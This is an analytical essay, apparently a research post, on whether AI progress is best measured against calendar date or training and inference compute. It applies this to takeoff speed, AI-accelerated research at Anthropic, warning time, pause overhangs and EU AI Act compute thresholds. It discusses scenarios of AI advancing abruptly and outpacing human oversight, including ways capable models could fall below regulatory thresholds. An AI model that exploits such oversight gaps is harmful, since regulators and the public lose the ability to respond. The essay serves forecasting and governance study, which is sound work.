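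This is less impressive as a forecast, because the growth rates came partly from models released after GPT-3. Data from before GPT-3 gave growth of 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 times for frontier models. Those rates would predict training compute for GPT-4 of about 8 × 10^24 to 7 × 10^25 FLOP.

A good fit reveals little about the cause, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model's score depends only on its training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP scores 100, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points. The usual compute for a leading model starts at 10^24 FLOP and grows fivefold a year, but developers alternate between using twice and half the usual amount.

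| Year | Compute relative to usual | Training compute (FLOP) | Score | Best straight line by date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | double | 2 × 10^24 | 103 | 100.6 |
| 1 | half | 2.5 × 10^24 | 104 | 107.6 |
| 2 | double | 5 × 10^25 | 117 | 114.6 |
| 3 | half | 6.3 × 10^25 | 118 | 121.6 |
| 4 | double | 1.25 × 10^27 | 131 | 128.6 |

The line fitted to date has an R² of 0.92, even though we assumed date has no effect of its own. If we instead assume that scores rise 7 points a year regardless of compute, the line fitted to compute also has an R² of 0.92. We should therefore expect values above 0.91 for both inputs whether date, compute or a mixture of the two drives progress.

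Compute is the true cause in this example and fits perfectly, but measurement error would hide that in real data. In Epoch AI's database of more than 3,500 models, a compute figure labelled "Confident" is accurate only to within a factor of three, which equals 4.8 points here. A "Likely" figure can be wrong by a factor of ten, or 10 points. The line by date is never wrong by more than 3.6 points.

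A release that departs much further from the usual compute is more informative. Suppose a developer releases a model in year 5 that used a tenth of the usual compute. Its release date predicts a score of about 136, while its compute predicts 125, a difference that even a rough measurement could detect.

### The releases that separate them

DeepSeek-V3 is the clearest such case among the language models discussed so far. If compute had grown fivefold a year from GPT-4's level, a leading model in December 2024 would have used about 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP. V3 used roughly a hundredth of that, and less than a sixth of GPT-4's compute. Ho and colleagues' LLaMA results imply an average gain of 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, so compute alone predicts a score of about 119 for V3. Epoch AI's calendar line for models without long reasoning predicts about 134, and V3 scored 133.1.

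GPT-5 provides similar evidence, though its compute is less certain. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue the earlier pattern of hundredfold increases. If Epoch AI is right that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, and GPT-4.5 used at most 15 times GPT-4's compute, GPT-5 reached the calendar trend with less than a third of the 10^27 FLOP.

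In both models, compute predicts capability badly unless date is also taken into account. We can't tell from them what would happen if a developer suddenly used ten times more compute than usual, because none of these language models was trained with such a jump. The nearest example is AlphaGo, where extra hardware explained much of the surprise, although that hardware was used to choose moves rather than to train the system.

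DeepSeek-R1 is also informative, but a list of training runs may not show it separately. Epoch AI counts V3 and R1 as one model when it projects how many models will pass given levels of compute. This makes sense for counting large runs, but it leaves out one of the few cases in which capability rose while compute hardly changed.

### The missing compute figures

More departures may have happened since, but outsiders would need compute figures to recognise them. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited the public record up to 12 August 2026. It covers 62 systems, of which 27 are closed (the developer keeps the model's parameters private) and 35 are open-weight (anyone can download the parameters).

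All 35 open-weight systems in the sample have an estimate of training compute, but 19 closed systems do not, including every closed release from 2026. METR's time horizon figures cover 26 closed systems and no open-weight ones.

| Available figures | Systems |
|---|---|
| Training compute only | 36 |
| METR time horizon only | 19 |
| Both | 7 |
| Neither | 0 |

Only the seven systems with both figures can appear on a graph of time horizon against training compute. Costa notes that they cluster in time and that nobody chose them to represent different developers or designs. A line through them can look smooth without showing whether compute, better methods or longer reasoning caused the gains. Disclosure also varies with the developer, the date and whether the model is open, so a researcher who drops the systems without compute figures will learn mostly about older closed models.

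The audit is a single-author preprint, and Costa selected the sample for his own analysis, so 19 out of 27 isn't an industry-wide rate. Epoch AI's totals support the general pattern but can't confirm his exact counts, because they don't separate closed models from open ones. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted 70 notable base models from 2023, of which 44 had known training compute. The number with known compute had been growing by 18% a year and the total by 12%, so Epoch AI projected that the share with known compute would rise.

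Coverage of frontier models seems to have worsened. In July 2026 the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still that of Grok 4, released a year earlier. At the usual growth rate, a run five times as large would have appeared by then. Growth may have paused, but Costa's results make it more likely that developers have kept larger runs secret.

Developers also withhold numbers that outsiders need for both of the usual ways to estimate training compute. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, a chapter of its 2026 AI Index, reports that parameter counts, dataset sizes and training durations are no longer public for several of the most resource-intensive systems. In another chapter, Stanford HAI (2026) reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on disclosure, rose from 37 to 58 between 2023 and 2024 and then fell to 40 in 2025.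 Compute was one of the major gaps in disclosure.

Estimates of a whole company's computing capacity are a partial substitute for figures on individual models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of how much capacity five leading developers use for research, training and inference. These estimates can put an upper bound on the size of a training run, but they don't show how a company divided its chips among models.

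METR's time-horizon programme supplied 52 of the 71 substantive capability measurements in Costa's record, so an error in its tasks or human baselines could affect most of them. When METR revised its test, each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. A graph that joins the two versions without a correction can seem to show faster progress, whether it plots capability against date or compute. Costa's comparison has only seven systems, and he estimates that reliably detecting a 10% change of scale would take about 31.

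### What this means for the newest models

Most recent claims about the pace of AI measure progress by date. Epoch AI's finding that its index has risen 14 points a year since September 2024 requires only scores and release dates, and the model table behind its earlier finding of an acceleration has no compute column. The lack of compute data doesn't weaken the calendar trend, but the trend doesn't show whether the newest models gained more than their compute would predict.

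Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, 12.5 points more than GPT-5 had scored ten months earlier. That gain was on trend by date. At 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, compute alone could explain it if Anthropic used about 25 times as much as OpenAI had used for GPT-5. If Anthropic used only four times as much, roughly the usual growth over ten months, compute would explain about 5 points, and the model would be 7 points above the compute trend. Without public compute figures for both models, we can't tell which happened.

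METR said that faster growth in training compute did not cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic. It saw data from inside the company and may well be right, but outsiders can't repeat the check without compute figures for the models involved. They would also need such figures to check Epoch AI's prediction that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. A high score for GPT-6 Astra wouldn't confirm the prediction, because GPT-5 had already beaten GPT-4.5 with less training compute.

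### Scores without tokens or costs

Comparisons by inference compute need different figures, which benchmark tables often omit. The table for Epoch AI's index names some settings, such as "high" for o3 and "32k thinking" for Claude Opus 4.5, but doesn't give the number of tokens each model used or what the test cost. A label like "high" has no fixed meaning across companies, and a thinking budget is a limit that a model may not reach. Costa cites research showing that a test with one fixed budget can understate some systems' capability or change how systems rank.

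Some evaluators publish costs as well as scores. ARC Prize reports a cost per task, which made the comparison of o3 with later models possible. According to Costa, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported capability, token budgets and total cost together in its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The center also controlled the scaffold, so differences between models were less likely to come from the surrounding software.

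For some releases, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, lists each effort setting as a separate entry. Its *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5* compares six versions of the first model with five of the second. At low effort, GPT-6 Astra costs $0.82 per task and Claude Opus 5 costs $1.10. At their highest settings, GPT-6 Astra scores 53 on the company's intelligence index and Claude Opus 5 scores 51. With a score and a cost for every setting, a reader can draw a curve for each model and compare the two at equal spending.

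Even these figures don't measure inference compute. A dollar price includes the developer's profit margin and depends on the developer's hardware. Token counts avoid both problems, but two models that generate the same number of tokens may differ greatly in FLOP, because the computation per token depends on the number of parameters in use. Developers of closed models rarely disclose that number.

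## Which axis each argument needs

The right axis for a graph of AI capability depends on the argument people want to test, so they would still have to choose one even with complete figures for training compute, tokens and cost. Six common arguments about AI rely on claims about jumps or steady trends, and they don't all need the same axis.

### How abruptly advanced AI will arrive

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2018 that advanced AI would transform the economy over years rather than overnight. He reasoned that because many developers are trying to build useful AI, someone can usually build a slightly worse system before anyone can build an extraordinary one. Weaker systems will therefore have changed the economy before the strongest arrive. He expects a complete four-year period in which world output doubles before the first one-year period in which it does. Doubling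 in four years takes growth of 19% a year, so even in this "slow takeoff" the world economy would grow far faster than it ever has.

Christiano's conclusion is about the calendar axis, but his premises involve compute. Capability rises smoothly over calendar time if it responds smoothly to compute, compute grows without jumps, and methods improve in small steps. Competition makes all three more likely. If cheap extra hardware or an easy new method offered a large gain, some developer would probably have used it already.

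AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reaches a similar conclusion from the history of technology. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) AI Impacts argues that jumps of more than ten years' progress are rare in other technologies, and it found no convincing reason to expect AGI to be different. It had verified only about five such jumps when it called the base rate "extremely low", but its later investigation found them in 20 of 38 trends. It expected those trends to contain jumps, but the claim that jumps are rare still looks weaker than it did.

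Eliezer Yudkowsky, Christiano's best-known opponent on this question, thinks new insights could make AI advance abruptly. He points to human evolution, in which brains grew to roughly three times the size of a chimpanzee's within several million years of our common ancestor, yet only humans developed science and industry. If fairly small changes to a brain had such large effects, a few changes to an AI system might too.

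This can apply to AI in two ways, which need different evidence. In the first, intelligence depends on a simple method that researchers haven't found. Its discovery would appear as a jump in capability at fixed compute, because the same chips would suddenly run a much better system. In the second, researchers already have the right method and only lack hardware. Capability would then rise steeply when plotted against compute, as it may have done with brain size.

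AI Impacts doubts both versions. People have invented many simple things, but few caused large jumps. If extra hardware brought outsized gains, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it by the time they approached AGI. The comparison with chimpanzees is also uncertain, because evolution wasn't selecting for science or industry. A chimpanzee-sized brain optimised for them might do much better. Human success may also owe more to language and shared knowledge than to individual intelligence.

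Reasoning training is the closest recent case to a hidden insight. Epoch AI's central estimate is that it was equivalent to about ten times as much pretraining compute, but the jump in Epoch's index equaled only about nine months of progress. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI showed that the approach worked. A large gain at fixed compute therefore gave a modest and short-lived lead, as Christiano would expect. Yudkowsky could answer that the next insight may be larger. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 9 index points, a method would have to match a roughly 1,300-fold increase to put its developer two years ahead of the present trend.

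However, society could be overtaken by events without any new discovery. A sudden increase in spending could also make capability jump when plotted against calendar time, and so could growth too fast for any response to keep up. AI Impacts makes the point about fast growth when discussing an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves the systems that improve AI. Each advance might come only slightly faster than the last, but the result could look much like a jump from the outside.

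Smooth progress in capability can also produce a jump in its effects. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but the speed of crossing the Atlantic jumped with the first non-stop flight. An AI system might cause a similar jump when it becomes just reliable enough to work without supervision. A smooth compute curve is evidence against a hidden insight, but it can't rule out a jump in effects.

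### Forecasts when compute growth slows

Many forecasts extend a trend by date. If the length of tasks that AI can complete has doubled every seven months, they assume it will keep doing so. That assumption requires the causes of past progress to continue at the same rate, and growth in compute is one of the main causes. A forecaster who expects compute growth to slow needs to know how capability depends on compute as well as how capability has changed over time.

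*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), by Whitfill and colleagues, connects the two with a simple formula:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

Suppose compute and the time horizon have both been doubling twice a year. If compute slows to one doubling a year, the formula predicts that the horizon will also double once a year.

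The delay is longer for more distant milestones. If the slowdown begins two years from now, a horizon six doublings away arrives after four years instead of three, and one ten doublings away arrives after eight years instead of five. The delay is also longer for a stricter standard of reliability. The 80% horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, is shorter than the 50% horizon, so it reaches any given length later and more of the increase comes after compute growth has slowed.

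Whitfill and colleagues estimated the past relationship from OpenAI's models alone, because it had the most data on both quantities. For future compute, they used OpenAI's spending projections to 2030 and assumed that growth would then continue at the 2029–2030 rate. Their forecast therefore depends on one company's history and on spending plans that the company may change.

The formula also makes the strong assumption that the horizon stops growing if compute does, so better algorithms can't keep raising it on their own. This could happen if researchers need ever more compute for experiments to find better algorithms. Ho and colleagues' split between compute and methods suggests a less severe slowdown if methods keep improving as before. If the logarithmic growth of compute were halved, the capability index would still rise at about 77% of its former rate, compared with 50% under the formula.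 If compute stopped growing, the index would still rise at 54% of its former rate.

The forum post *METR Time Horizons* objects that horizons recently stopped tracking compute. In 2024 and 2025 the horizon doubled about every three and a half months, although compute wasn't growing any faster than before. After two years at that rate, the horizon is about ten times as long as it would have been if it had doubled every seven months. The post attributes this gain, roughly two years of ordinary progress, to reinforcement learning that took only a fraction of total training compute. If developers can keep finding methods like this, a compute slowdown will matter less than the formula predicts.

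Developers can't keep scaling up reinforcement learning as rapidly once it takes up a large share of compute. The post's best guess was a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but Epoch AI's index showed no sign of one by June 2026. A line drawn through release dates doesn't account for this limit or separate growth in compute from better methods. Forecasters therefore need a separate assumption for each, and they should state whether progress in methods depends on growth in compute.

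### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

AI systems now write code and run experiments for the companies that develop them. If this speeds up research, capability should rise faster over calendar time. But a steeper calendar trend alone doesn't show that AI is the cause, because developers may also have increased compute faster, hired more people or found a good method without AI's help. The argument needs a calendar trend corrected for compute, and then evidence about the remaining causes.

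METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt at this so far. Over 11 weeks, METR studied unreleased models' benchmark scores and Anthropic's compute and staffing records, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

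METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and a rough calculation makes that plausible. If Anthropic's earlier rate was 14 index points a year, like the public frontier's, accelerating to 1.9 times that rate would add 12.6 points a year. At 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, gaining those points from compute alone would have required Anthropic's training compute to grow about 125-fold a year instead of fivefold.

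If compute kept growing at the old rate, methods must have accelerated more than AI progress as a whole. An earlier forum post, *My picture of the present in AI*, guessed that better algorithms supplied 60% to 80% of that progress. On that split, for overall progress to be 1.9 times as fast as before, methods must improve 2.1 to 2.5 times as fast.

The central estimate of the acceleration is uncertain. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Epoch AI's public frontier rose at almost the same rate in the ten months after GPT-5 as in the year before, so part of Anthropic's acceleration may be the company catching up with the frontier. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually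 slow, which would make its later growth look more impressive. It also warns that the benchmarks favour tasks with checkable answers.

A single release would be much weaker evidence. In the spring, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's Mythos model might owe its lead to an unusually large increase in training compute that the company couldn't sustain. METR's data on later, unreleased models suggest that a one-off increase isn't the whole explanation, but outsiders can't check the data.

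It is harder to tell how much of the acceleration AI caused. According to Lorica, METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. Staff reports support a large effect, but faster work by researchers doesn't speed up the whole process equally, because research also depends on compute, as a July note on Anthropic's researchers explains (METR, 2026). Its author guesses that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive before overall research and development doubled in speed. *My picture of the present in AI* had estimated that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering raised overall progress by only 15% to 20%.

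Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended this in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says revealing the causes of the speed-up could help other developers go faster. He agrees that AI is accelerating the company's research, but says it is hard to tell by how much. The evidence for an acceleration at Anthropic is therefore fairly strong, but the estimate of AI's share in it rests largely on METR's judgement.

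An acceleration also needn't sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. This puts the question at fixed compute. They work with elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows a 1% rise in another. Progress accelerates by itself if

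direct effect + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on research) > 1

The direct effect is how much existing algorithms help or hinder the search for better ones. The second term is the feedback through AI, in which better algorithms make more capable models, which find further improvements. In a made-up example, the direct effect is 0.4, the effect of algorithms on AI capability is 0.8, and AI's effect on research is 0.5. The total is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, so growth slows unless someone adds people or compute. If AI's effect on research rises to 0.9, the total becomes 1.12, and growth speeds up without any new inputs.

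From the available data, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each additional index point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents appeared, though it seems to be rising. Both numbers are very uncertain. Their paper came out in September, before METR's assessment. The two results are compatible, because Anthropic's research can accelerate while still depending on more compute each year.

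### How much warning people get

Governments, companies and outside evaluators need months to respond to a new danger. If a dangerous capability follows its first clear sign by less time than that, safeguards will come too late. This argument needs the calendar axis because it depends on how much time passes between the sign and the capability.

The public frontier normally gains about 3 index points in 11 weeks, slightly more than GPT-5's lead over the previous record. METR's work at Anthropic shows how long even a well-informed response can take. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from the models it had on 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. The public learned this on 5 November, 113 days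 later. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that the risk report Anthropic published in August understated the acceleration.

Smooth progress relative to compute is not very reassuring if spending on compute can jump. The hypothetical developer that used 30 times the compute after six months was exactly on the compute trend, but a regulator who expected ordinary growth would have had almost two years less to prepare than planned.

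A smooth compute curve can still help the developer, who can forecast the full run's results from smaller models, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. If the full run takes 100 days, a run with a hundredth of the compute takes one day on the same chips, so the developer could have a forecast about three months before the full model is ready. That may be enough time to prepare tests or stop the run, but probably not to pass a law.

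The forecast may also miss the ability that matters. In their work on Pythia, Schaeffer and colleagues found that predictions of school mathematics performance from compute were reliable only within about two orders of magnitude. A new method whose advantage grows with scale would show a smaller advantage in small tests than in the final model. Outsiders get no warning unless the developer shares the results.

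Steady progress by date gives people more time to respond, but they may get used to each small gain and never see a moment that calls for action. A visible jump could warn them better if it came while the systems were still too weak to cause serious harm. Unreleased models make such an early warning less likely, because a graph by release date shows a jump weeks or months after it happened inside the company.

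### Pauses and unused hardware

Some people oppose a pause in AI training because it could create a compute overhang, a stock of hardware that developers could use for training but haven't. A pause stops large training runs while factories keep making chips. When it ends, developers can use all the accumulated hardware at once, so the pause may replace gradual progress with a sudden jump.

The conclusion about calendar time rests on premises about compute. If the compute available for the largest run keeps growing fivefold a year during a two-year pause, the first run afterwards can use 25 times as much as the last one before it. At 9 points per tenfold increase, the extra compute adds 12.6 points. If methods also improved as usual during the pause, the total gain would be about 28 points.

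AI Impacts' formula would count no jump in this case, because the gain equals two years of progress and two years have passed. People would still see all that progress arrive in the few months of one training run. Whether this is worse than having no pause depends on how they used the time. If they prepared, they would face the same models on the same date with better safeguards.

The weakest premise is that hardware would accumulate at the normal rate. Most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending, and developers have less reason to buy training chips when they can't use them for training. If spending on the largest run stayed at its old level and only chip performance per dollar improved, growing 1.5-fold a year, compute would grow 2.25-fold in two years instead of 25-fold. The sudden gain from compute would then be about 3 points. However, companies might still buy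 chips to serve customers and switch them to training later. How much that would help depends on how similar serving and training hardware are and how much demand remains for the older models.

Methods might also improve more slowly during a pause, because researchers would have less chance to learn from large runs. Governments could end the pause in stages. If each new run could use at most four times the compute of the last, it would take three steps to reach 25 times the starting compute. This would replace one large jump with several smaller ones, if developers obeyed the limits.

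AI Impacts considers a related argument about the hardware needed to run AI. Training usually takes far more computation than running one copy of the finished model, so a developer who has just trained an advanced system can immediately run many copies. AI Impacts replies that these copies would replace slightly worse software already running on many machines. That is reasonable when progress is continuous, but less so after a pause, when the old and new models could be years of progress apart. AI Impacts also says it would expect hardware to cause a jump only if the chance to use much more of it appeared suddenly, and the end of a pause could create such a chance.

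### Training thresholds and test intervals

Rules based on compute rest on a different argument. More capable models can do more harm, capability rises with training compute, and developers know a run's compute before they know what the model can do. Regulators can therefore use training compute to decide which models need closer attention.

The European Union's AI Act follows this reasoning. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The developer then has to test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

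DeepSeek-R1 shows how better methods weaken such a threshold. GPT-4, at an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, is above it. R1 used about a third of the threshold compute but scored 13.5 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index. A threshold high enough to single out the most capable models in 2023 therefore missed a much better one less than two years later.

The Act partly protects against this. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or number of users, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it doesn't pose that risk. The Commission can also change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. The compute total includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

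The Commission's July 2025 guidelines added a rough test for when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties. The modification must use more than a third of the original model's training compute. R1's additional training used about 5% as much compute as V3's training, so an outside company that had turned V3 into R1 would have been far below the limit, despite a gain of 6.6 index points.

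Inference scaling creates another gap, because the Act counts only computation used to improve a model before deployment. OpenAI's preview of o3 gained 11.8 points on ARC-AGI-1 when it used 172 times as much computation per puzzle, and none of that extra computation would count towards a training threshold. Two customers can get different capabilities from the same model, depending on how much they spend on each answer.

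Training compute works as a first filter because it is easier to measure in advance than capability, but it can't be the only test. Extra inference may help mainly when a model has learned to use it. GPT-4o, for example, gained only 4.1 points on the AIME from a vote over 64 answers. If so, a rule that covered the training of reasoning models would also cover much of the danger from inference. But R1 learned to use extra inference with so little additional compute that this training would barely count toward a threshold.

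Anthropic tried to account for better methods by measuring effective compute. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, required tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) gives the example of a model with twice the physical compute and twice the algorithmic efficiency, which together make a fourfold increase. Under this rule, a developer can't avoid tests by using better algorithms instead of more hardware.

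How many months the interval lasts depends on how quickly methods improve. If physical compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve tenfold, effective compute quadruples in a little over four months. Across Epoch AI's range for methods, from 2 to 50 times a year, quadrupling takes between three and seven months. The developer also has to decide when two models perform equally well. METR points out that researchers have often judged this by accuracy in predicting text, which misses improvements from reasoning training. If Anthropic had relied on that measure alone, a model could have become much better at solving problems without triggering a test.

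The 2023 version of the policy therefore had a calendar trigger as well, requiring tests every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. A 2024 revision kept the fourfold figure for areas relevant to the risks and added another trigger, six months' worth of accumulated gains of this kind. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version built around Risk Reports, such as the one METR reviewed. These reports can consider unreleased models and the speed of research directly, without converting everything into compute, but they rely more on judgement. Anthropic and METR disagreed about whether the July models might have crossed the early-warning threshold, and thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seems to have been crossed already.

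The table gives the axis that each argument needs. The argument about abrupt arrival takes two rows because its parts need different evidence.

| Argument | Axis | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden insight could make AI advance abruptly | Capability at fixed compute | A better method raises capability without more hardware |
| AI could overtake society's ability to respond | Calendar | A step or steep slope by date is enough, whatever causes it |
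| Progress will slow if compute growth slows | Compute, with a forecast of compute by date | A calendar trend assumes that its causes continue at the same rate |
| AI is speeding up its own development | Calendar, corrected for compute | Faster growth in compute could also make the trend steeper |
| Institutions will have enough warning | Calendar, with compute for tests on smaller runs | People respond in months, but developers can forecast from small models |
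| A pause could lead to a later jump | Calendar for the jump, compute for its cause | Unused hardware could allow years of growth in compute at once |
| Regulators can identify risky models by compute | Training and inference compute, adjusted for methods | Better methods and longer reasoning raise capability below a training threshold |
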